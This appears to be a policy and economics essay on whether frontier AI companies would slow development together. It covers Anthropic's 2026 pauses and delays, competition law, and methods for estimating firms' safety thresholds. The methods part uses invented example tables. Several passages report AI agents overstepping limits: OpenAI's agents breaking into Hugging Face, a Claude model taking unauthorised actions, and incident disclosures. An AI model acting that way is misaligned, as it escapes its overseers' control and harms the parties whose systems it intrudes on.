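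Anthropic's June call came in a report, *When AI Builds Itself*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's warning that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. This objection applies to any agreement that requires every rival to join. An offer to slow down once a stated group of close competitors had joined would have been harder to dismiss.

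The summer pauses didn't depend on what rivals did. Axios reported Altman saying that OpenAI had to pause training because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then revealed it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents had come to light in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. A company has good reason to stop and investigate such failures even if its competitors carry on, because the next one could bring lawsuits or drive away customers.

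The employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This was less than some of the coverage suggested, since the 1,224 signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to a headline collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026). Endorsing it required nothing of them because the letter asked the government to do the work.

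Amodei's essay of 12 September went further, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The other steps would need coordination across the industry, as IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes.

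Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Musk also pointed to his earlier proposal that companies review each other's models before release, and Hassabis to his own for an industry standards body. None of the three offered to slow down. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

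OpenAI's promise on evaluators is still the clearest case that year of one company matching another's safety measure, even if the access it later gave fell short. Amodei thinks unilateral acts often work this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method also suits practices that recruits notice and rivals can easily copy, and it would have to be far stronger to persuade a rival to give up months of development.

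### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, when a model learns its basic abilities from very large amounts of data. He said no incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

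UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

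Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. It proposed that Congress require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse.

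None of the rules about competitors in Anthropic's policy required this. Amodei's account of the race shows that the company had no clear lead. WPXI reported that he called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months.

Using modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research and development continue during the delay, so the company can start training from a better position. Six weeks may therefore be a substantial part of Anthropic's commercial lead but give society very little extra time.

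The waiting period could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

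Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei's essay within hours with a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every frontier company to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that the statement included no numerical limit, timetable or body to enforce the promise.

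Some rivals may slow down when the leader does, even if they don't intend to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies held back releases, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might not shrink. Limits on American computing power or research methods would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. A leader therefore risks less by pausing alone than it might think if its rivals depend on its work. This doesn't help Anthropic against Google or OpenAI, which are already near the frontier.

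### Why the share price says little about the cost

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. Investors had several reasons to buy other than the delay, so the rise is weak evidence that they thought restraint cost the company little.

Above all, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. The shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday, ahead of the addition, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). On the Monday they were up about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures quoted in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), so roughly half the day's rise came later. Several brokers had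 also begun to recommend the stock, according to *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial website 中财网.

The delay was already partly known. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share offering, that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). Investors who read it could have allowed for the delay before the shares began trading on 19 November.

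The price was also volatile, ranging from $73.85 to $123.20 between 25 November and 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Even a rise caused entirely by Amodei's essay would be hard to interpret, because he also proposed a law in it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI start-up, argued that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers. Investors who agreed with him might have bought the shares for that reason, even if they thought the delay would be expensive.

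Anthropic's accounts give better reasons to expect a cost. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before its IPO, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Delaying a model could therefore lose the company a good deal of money, but only from the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale. The company also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that didn't adopt them.

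### Could a rival check the delay?

People outside Anthropic never saw the original November date and may not see training begin. Tech Trenches concludes that the delay is a pause outsiders can't see, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to end it. It accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, but the prospectus confirms only a delay of more than a month. A rival can't tell from it how fast Anthropic was going before or what other research it was doing.

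The 14-day rule is even harder to check because safety work is exempt, and much of the work that makes a model safer could also make it more capable. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge which work counts as safety, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone is checking the 14 days or will publish records of how Anthropic uses a new model. An evaluator with access to those records could check the rule fairly easily. Until one does, a competitor has little reason to treat the rule as assurance.

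Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. The November measures went a little further. However, much of the work during the delay protects Anthropic's models from theft, which is also in the company's commercial interest. Even if rivals could confirm every detail, they wouldn't learn whether Anthropic would accept a six-month delay to match a rival's restraint, because this six-week delay helps Anthropic protect itself and improve its next model.

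### What competition law allows

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem that a company slowing down alone does not. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic can delay its own model and hope that Google will follow, because acting alone involves no agreement. If the two companies agreed to delay their models, they would be limiting what customers could buy, and courts are very strict about agreements between competitors to limit output.

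Such an agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance with shared tests or technical standards, since courts usually weigh the benefits of these against any harm to competition.

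Even a public offer to match a rival's restraint could carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out the terms on which it would stop undercutting its main rival. The case concerned prices and ended in a settlement, so it is uncertain how far the same reasoning would apply to safety. But it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements of support, which help a rival least when it is deciding whether to slow down.

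Alaga and Schuett suggested separate commitments and warnings from an auditor as ways to avoid an illegal agreement, but these would help only if each company decided alone. Courts have found illegal agreements among competitors who coordinated through a third party, so a joint pause arranged by an auditor could also be illegal.

Competition law can also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel emissions more than the law required. AI companies that agreed to do no more than a common minimum could face similar legal action. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard doesn't have this problem, as long as Anthropic makes that decision independently.

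Companies can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for a law. American competition law generally allows rivals to lobby together, and if Congress imposed a waiting period on all of them, they wouldn't need an agreement of their own. This may be partly why the companies' statements in 2026 contained many appeals to governments and few offers to each other. But asking for a law leaves them dependent on politicians. Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). The White House later backed embedded evaluators across the industry in an accord on superintelligence, but the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November still had no bill or sponsor in Congress.

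## How could a firm's threshold be estimated from what it does?

An observer can narrow down a firm's threshold from its conduct if the firm sometimes invests in safety and sometimes skimps. Suppose a firm with four rivals invests whenever two or more of them do, and stops when only one does. Its participation threshold, the number of rivals that must invest before it will, is two. An observer could work this out from the following invented record.

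| Quarter | Rivals that invest | What the firm does | Thresholds that fit the record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Invests | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Invests | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 | Skimps | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Invests | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | Skimps | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | Invests | 2 |

When the firm invests, its threshold can't be higher than the number of rivals investing, and when it skimps, its threshold must be higher. This works only if the rivals change their conduct. If all four had invested every quarter, the observer couldn't have told a conditional cooperator from a firm that would have invested anyway.

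A firm's threshold also gives a rough idea of its costs. In the five-airline example, screening saved an airline 51 if one rival screened and 64 if two did, so an airline with a threshold of two must have a screening cost between 51 and 64.

The observer also has to know how soon the firm learns what its rivals are doing. Suppose the observer wrongly assumed that the firm reacts a quarter late. The firm would then seem to have invested once after four rivals did and twice after only one did, but to have skimped after three did and after two did. No threshold fits that pattern, and the firm would look more like a free-rider that pays for safety mainly when others stop.

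### When costs change unseen

A firm that ignores its rivals could produce the same record. Suppose its safety work costs 40 in quarters 1, 2, 4 and 6, but 105 in quarters 3 and 5, when computing power is scarce. With the savings from the airline example, investing is worth between 41 and 100, so the firm invests at a cost of 40 and skimps at 105, whatever its rivals do. The shortage raises its rivals' costs too, so fewer of them invest in those quarters.

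An observer who couldn't see these costs would still conclude that the threshold was two. A government that relied on this estimate might pay a second rival to invest in quarter 5, expecting the firm to follow, but the firm would keep skimping.

### Firms that move together

Firms that face the same events often change course together, whether or not they respond to each other, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether one influenced another. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so it reflects any influence they have on one another as well as everything else that affects them.

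Suppose two identical firms each raise their safety budgets by $2 million for every one-point rise in some measure of danger. They may be reacting to the danger alone, or partly to each other's budgets. All three explanations in the table fit the data equally well, but they predict different effects from a law that forces only one of the firms to spend more.

| Direct response to one point of danger | Share of the rival's increase that each firm matches | What the other firm adds if a law makes one spend $10 million more |
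|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | Nothing |
| $1 million | Half | $5 million |
| $0.5 million | Three quarters | $7.5 million |

Manski also found that researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whom people compare themselves with. The firm in the six-quarter record might be watching only its largest rival. If that rival invested in quarters 1, 2, 4 and 6, then "invest when the largest rival does" fits the record as well as "invest when two rivals do". Persuading two small rivals to invest would get the firm to invest under the second rule but not the first.

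AI companies have faced several shared shocks. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' letter on pacing soon afterwards, but they may have been responding to the break-in and to their own staff rather than to each other.

In September 2026 the two companies also disclosed information about their internal AI systems within a day of each other. OpenAI first reported six incidents of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and Anthropic then published measurements of how far AI was automating its research. The timing is weak evidence that one company was matching the other, because such reports probably take longer than a day to prepare and both companies were under pressure. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own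 successor* mentions a researcher's widely shared resignation from Anthropic, an order from California's governor and a bill in Congress that would punish developers of superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison.

### A shock to one firm alone

An event that directly changes only one firm's conduct can help show whether other firms are responding to that firm or changing by coincidence. As *Policy Interventions, Low-level Equilibria and Social Interactions* (Moffitt, 2001) explains, if a subsidy or tax applies to one member of a group and has no direct effect on the others, any change in what the others do must be a response to that member.

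Suppose a court settlement requires one AI company to hire more safety staff. It ends up with 100 more, and a rival not covered by the settlement ends up with 40 more. If nothing else changed, the rival adds 0.4 staff for each one the first company adds. This holds even if the first company hires more than the settlement requires because its rival is hiring, since 100 and 40 are the total increases after both have adjusted.

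Something like this happened in late September 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, as L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports. A researcher could check whether OpenAI's rivals then delayed their own models. But a bad test result at OpenAI might persuade rivals that their own models were dangerous too, and they would then slow down regardless of what OpenAI did. A settlement over an old privacy complaint would be a cleaner test, because rivals would learn nothing new about the danger from it.

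Moffitt points out that researchers can also solve the problem by putting people into groups at random. People who have never met share no history that would make them behave alike, so any similarity within a group must come from their influence on each other. This is possible in a laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that winners who often chose unsafe development tended to have opponents who did too, and that the correlation was stronger when the maximum risk was higher. If the pairing was effectively random, this is evidence that the players influenced each other. But nobody can assign Google's competitors at random, and companies that join a voluntary agreement may already have been alike.

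### When theory allows two outcomes

Researchers can also estimate thresholds by modeling firms' choices as a game and finding the payoffs for which the game's predictions best fit those choices. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Empirical models of discrete games*, developed methods of this kind by extending models of how a single person chooses. Assurance games are difficult to estimate this way because the same payoffs can lead to two different outcomes.

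Suppose two firms each have a private cost of safety, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A firm invests without its rival if its cost is below 0.3, and alongside its rival if its cost is below 0.7. The firms know each other's costs, but the researcher doesn't.

| The two firms' costs | Chance | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One below 0.3, the other below 0.7 | 0.33 | Both invest |
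| Both between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.16 | Both invest or neither does |
| One below 0.3, the other above 0.7 | 0.18 | Only the first invests |
| One above 0.7, the other above 0.3 | 0.33 | Neither invests |

Theory therefore gives only a range for the chance that both firms invest, from 0.33 if they never coordinate on investing when they can to 0.49 if they always do.

A researcher who overlooks this will get probabilities that sum to 1.16: 0.49 that both firms could invest, 0.49 that both could hold back, and 0.18 that one invests alone. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) distinguishes incomplete models, such as this one, from incoherent ones. An incomplete model still rules out many outcomes, so a researcher can learn from it without knowing how firms choose between equilibria.

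One solution is to group the outcomes that theory can't separate. In the example, the chance that either both firms invest or neither does is 0.82, whichever equilibrium they choose. Bresnahan and Reiss used this approach to study firms deciding whether to enter a market. A rival's presence usually lowers a firm's profit there, so theory may not predict which firm enters but does predict how many will. For safety, this approach discards too much information. A 0.18 chance that one firm invests alone fits the cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, but it also fits two firms that ignore each other and invest whenever their cost is below 0.1.

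Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, keep the outcomes separate and accept a range of possible payoffs. They look for every set of payoffs that implies upper and lower limits on each outcome's frequency that contain the frequency in the data. Suppose that among many pairs of firms, both invest in 40% of cases, only one does in 18% and neither does in 42%. The cutoff for investing alone could then be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.35, and the cutoff for investing alongside a rival from 0.63 to 0.74.

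A researcher could get a single estimate of each cutoff by assuming that firms always choose the better equilibrium, which gives 0.24 and 0.63, or always the worse one, which gives 0.35 and 0.74. Both pairs of estimates would be wrong if the true cutoffs were 0.3 and 0.7 and firms coordinated on investing about 44% of the time when either outcome was possible.

The gap between the two cutoffs, which measures how much a firm's choice depends on its rival, has a narrower range and must be between 0.39 and 0.40. But this precision relies on the costs being independent. In these data each firm invests 49% of the time, so two unconnected firms would differ in about half of all cases. These firms differ in only 18%, either because they respond to each other or because the same events affect their costs. The reflection problem therefore remains unless the researcher can measure those events.

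Exact answers are possible if one firm's choice is sometimes certain for reasons the researcher can see. If a law forces firm A to invest, firm B invests 70% of the time, which is the cutoff for investing alongside a rival. If firm A is sure to skimp because it is nearly bankrupt, firm B invests 30% of the time. Ciliberto and Tamer note that Tamer's conditions for exact answers are hard to extend to games with more players.

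Ciliberto and Tamer's method has two advantages for studying safety. Researchers don't need to know in advance whether one firm's investment encourages or discourages another's, and either is plausible for AI companies. The method also allows some rivals to matter more than others. Ciliberto and Tamer applied it to American air routes and found that large airlines affected their competitors' profits differently from low-cost ones, and that an airline harmed rivals more at airports where it served more routes. A leading AI company's conduct may likewise matter more than that of several small ones, so simply counting careful rivals could be misleading.

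AI companies don't know each other's costs, but *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that Berry and Tamer extended the approach to firms with incomplete information. The small number of observations is a greater obstacle. Each air route counted as a separate market, whereas AI has a single frontier and a handful of firms. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) points out that having several equilibria can even help. If similar industries facing similar dangers settled at very different levels of safety, that would suggest firms were responding to each other, but this comparison can't be made with only one industry.

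### Asking for a whole response schedule

Manski concluded that behavioural data alone cannot support strong conclusions about social influence, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they act. For firms, the most useful account would be a response schedule like the table students in Zurich filled in. An interviewer could ask a chief executive how many weeks the company would delay its next training run if none, one, two, three or all four of its rivals delayed theirs by six weeks.

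Suppose the answers were 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 weeks. The company's participation threshold would then be two rivals for any delay at all, but four for a delay as long as theirs. The interviewer could also ask how likely a rival's delay would have to be before the company delayed too, which gives the belief threshold directly. Unlike a record of past conduct, these questions can cover situations that have never arisen and hold everything else constant.

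Executives have filled in parts of such a schedule in public. Hassabis's "I think so" covers the case in which every other company would pause. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's prospectus covers the case in which none does, since the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. Executives seldom discuss the cases in between, with one, two or three careful rivals, but those are the cases that determine a threshold.

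Anthropic's written policy covers one more case, in which the company promises a delay if every competitor at the frontier has contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic keeps that promise, its participation threshold has an upper limit. The policy also allows Anthropic to delay sooner, so it sets no lower limit.

Unlike the students in Zurich, who had money at stake, an executive risks nothing in an interview and may want to look responsible to regulators or encourage rivals to slow down. A company could give its answers consequences by handing an auditor a sealed schedule and agreeing to follow it. The auditor would compare all the schedules and tell each company only how long to delay. Competition law might forbid this for the same reasons it might forbid a joint pause.

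An easier check is to ask several people separately. If the chief executive says the company would keep paying for safety with one careful rival, and the finance director says it would need four, the threshold probably depends on whose view prevails. Researchers could also compare the answers with what the company later does, and give less weight to executives whose earlier answers were wrong.

### Calculating the cutoffs from profits and risk

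A third approach is to estimate the parameters of a model. For the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a researcher needs the growth in profits from a firm's own development (a), the damage from a rival's development (b), the speed of safety progress (g) and the hazard. Pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and racing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)a.

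Revenue is easier to use than profit, because the model assumes that profits are positive and Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to the L.A. Times. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That is a continuous growth rate of about 1.5 a year, while its rivals were also developing quickly. If all of this growth came from development, a − b would be 1.5. With safety advancing at half speed, pacing would become an equilibrium only once racing carried a 52% annual chance of disaster.

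This estimate is almost certainly too high. The model requires firms to discount future profits faster than profits grow when everyone races, and no ordinary company discounts at 150% a year. Growth this fast can't last, and some of it would have occurred without new development, as more customers adopted existing models. If continued development accounts for only a fifth of the growth, a − b is about 0.3. The lower cutoff is then a 14% annual chance of disaster if g is 0.5, and 3% if g is 0.9. Choosing between these values of g is mostly guesswork, because safety research has no agreed unit of progress.

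The upper cutoff requires separate estimates of a and b. A researcher could look at what happens to one company's revenue when another launches a model. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quotes Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the third quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Anthropic's had grown from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Both companies were therefore gaining customers quickly, which suggests that neither grew simply by taking customers from the other.

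Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI over the whole third quarter, but Mowshowitz mentions several possible reasons, including unpopular models of its own, worries about how long it keeps customers' data, and a possible summer lull. One quarter of results isn't enough to separate these from the effect of a better rival. With g at 0.5, the upper cutoff is an annual chance of about 22% if b is 0.2 and 42% if b is 0.8.

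The hazard is the hardest number to find. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, which is below every cutoff calculated above, so firms would race. A 50% chance over a decade would be about 7% a year, which is above the lower cutoff if g is 0.9 and below it if g is 0.5.

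The chance of human extinction may understate the relevant hazard, because a much smaller disaster could end a firm's profits if governments closed the industry afterwards. Predicting a firm's conduct also requires knowing how large its managers believe the hazard is, and they may disagree with their own researchers.

### What outsiders can observe

All of these methods need a measure of safety investment. One of the most direct is the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power in its AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company called the figure conservative because it counted work as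 capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

One week of data can't show how the share responds to rivals, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition. The share can also fall while safety investment rises. If a company doubled its research computing and increased the computing used for safety by 50%, the share would drop from 6% to 4.5%.

Second-hand reports of such figures need care because they can disagree about what a figure measures. Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which three news outlets explained differently. The Indian Express describes it as the share of AI-conducted research that was about safety, EconoTimes as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work, and Scripps News as the top of a range for safety monitoring.

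Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that independent evaluators will monitor measures like these, and that Anthropic would expect its numbers to shift if there were coordination on pacing the frontier. The company thus expects to respond to its rivals, but it doesn't say how many would have to take part or how far its numbers would move.

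Spending in dollars is harder to find. Anthropic's prospectus reports total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, of which $7.33 billion was for computing power to train and run models. Wang and Soni note that the prospectus gives no figure for safety research. If the July share had applied throughout 2025, and the company had used all its computing for research, safety computing would have cost about $440 million. The true figure on that definition must be lower, because much of the computing served customers.

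Securities filings are more reliable than blog posts, but companies write them to protect themselves. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. These page counts don't show how much either company spends on reducing those risks. Anthropic told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety investments were uncertain. That belief would give it a reason to invest in safety whatever its rivals did, though the uncertainty leaves open whether the reason is strong enough.

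Filings also cover companies unevenly. The L.A. Times reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 but that Altman had signalled it wouldn't go ahead. Google's AI work is part of a much larger listed company, which doesn't have to show its AI safety spending in its accounts.

Staff numbers are easy to collect from job advertisements, published papers and professional networking sites, but companies define safety work differently. A move between teams is more informative than a total, as when Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security in November 2026. An outsider would still need to know how many engineers the company had and how long the move lasted.

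The time a company spends testing a model before release is a closer measure of what it gives up for safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. But a shorter testing period may also reflect faster tests, since companies have automated many of them. A researcher would therefore have to record how many tests the company ran and whether it waited for the results before releasing the model.

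Outsiders can see a delay only if they know the original plan. Anthropic's training delay was weak evidence for this reason, as Tech Trenches argued. Delaying a release that has a publicly announced date is better evidence than delaying a privately scheduled training run.

Legally required disclosures should be more consistent, because a law can apply the same definitions to every company. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but not to report their safety spending. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes the law as relatively light-touch. Laws can also change during a study. Tech Trenches writes that a federal bill Anthropic was promoting in October 2026 would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though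 the company soon said it would revise that part.

Incident counts are especially easy to misread because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them, so a rising count may mean that the company is investing more in safety. OpenAI's six disclosures covered six months and were voluntary. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic screened more than a billion actions by its AI agents in August and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000.

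Independent ratings combine many of these signs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave Anthropic a C+ in its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the highest grade among the seven companies it assessed, and gave OpenAI a C. Such grades allow a rough comparison between companies, but they depend on the judgement of a few reviewers and partly on openness, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. Ratings are also published too rarely to show a company's response within a few months.

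### A study that researchers could carry out

The AI race experiment provides a published estimate of how competitors respond to each other, but the estimate is of a change in odds, not a threshold, and it comes from individual people. A study of companies would need better data than any company now publishes.

An evaluator that several companies already trust could collect the data. Every month for two years, five leading developers would report the computing they use for safety, their testing time and their planned release dates, all under the same definitions. The evaluator would keep the figures confidential and check them against the companies' internal records. Every six months, several decision-makers at each company would fill in a response schedule.

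The researchers would decide before the study began which events counted as shocks to only one company, so they couldn't pick ones that suited their conclusions. They would also record costs, shortages of computing power and publicised incidents that might affect every company. If more than one threshold fitted the data, they would publish the whole range.

Suppose three suitable events occurred in two years, each causing one company to slow down. Each event would give four rivals a chance to respond, making 12 observations. If the rival slowed down in five of them, the estimated response rate would be 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 68%. The real uncertainty would be greater, because four companies' responses to the same event aren't independent.

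The study could still show that companies respond to each other at all. If a company slowed down in only 10% of comparable periods without such an event, chance alone would produce five or more slowdowns out of 12 less than 1% of the time, again assuming independence.

The estimate for any one company would be much less precise. Suppose a company kept its pace when one rival slowed down, but slowed down too when all four rivals did. Its participation threshold would be two, three or four. Consistent response schedules might narrow this to one number, if the same executives' earlier answers had proved accurate. But if the company's costs could have changed between the two events, its threshold could have changed too, and the researchers would know only that it was at least two at the first event and at most four at the second.
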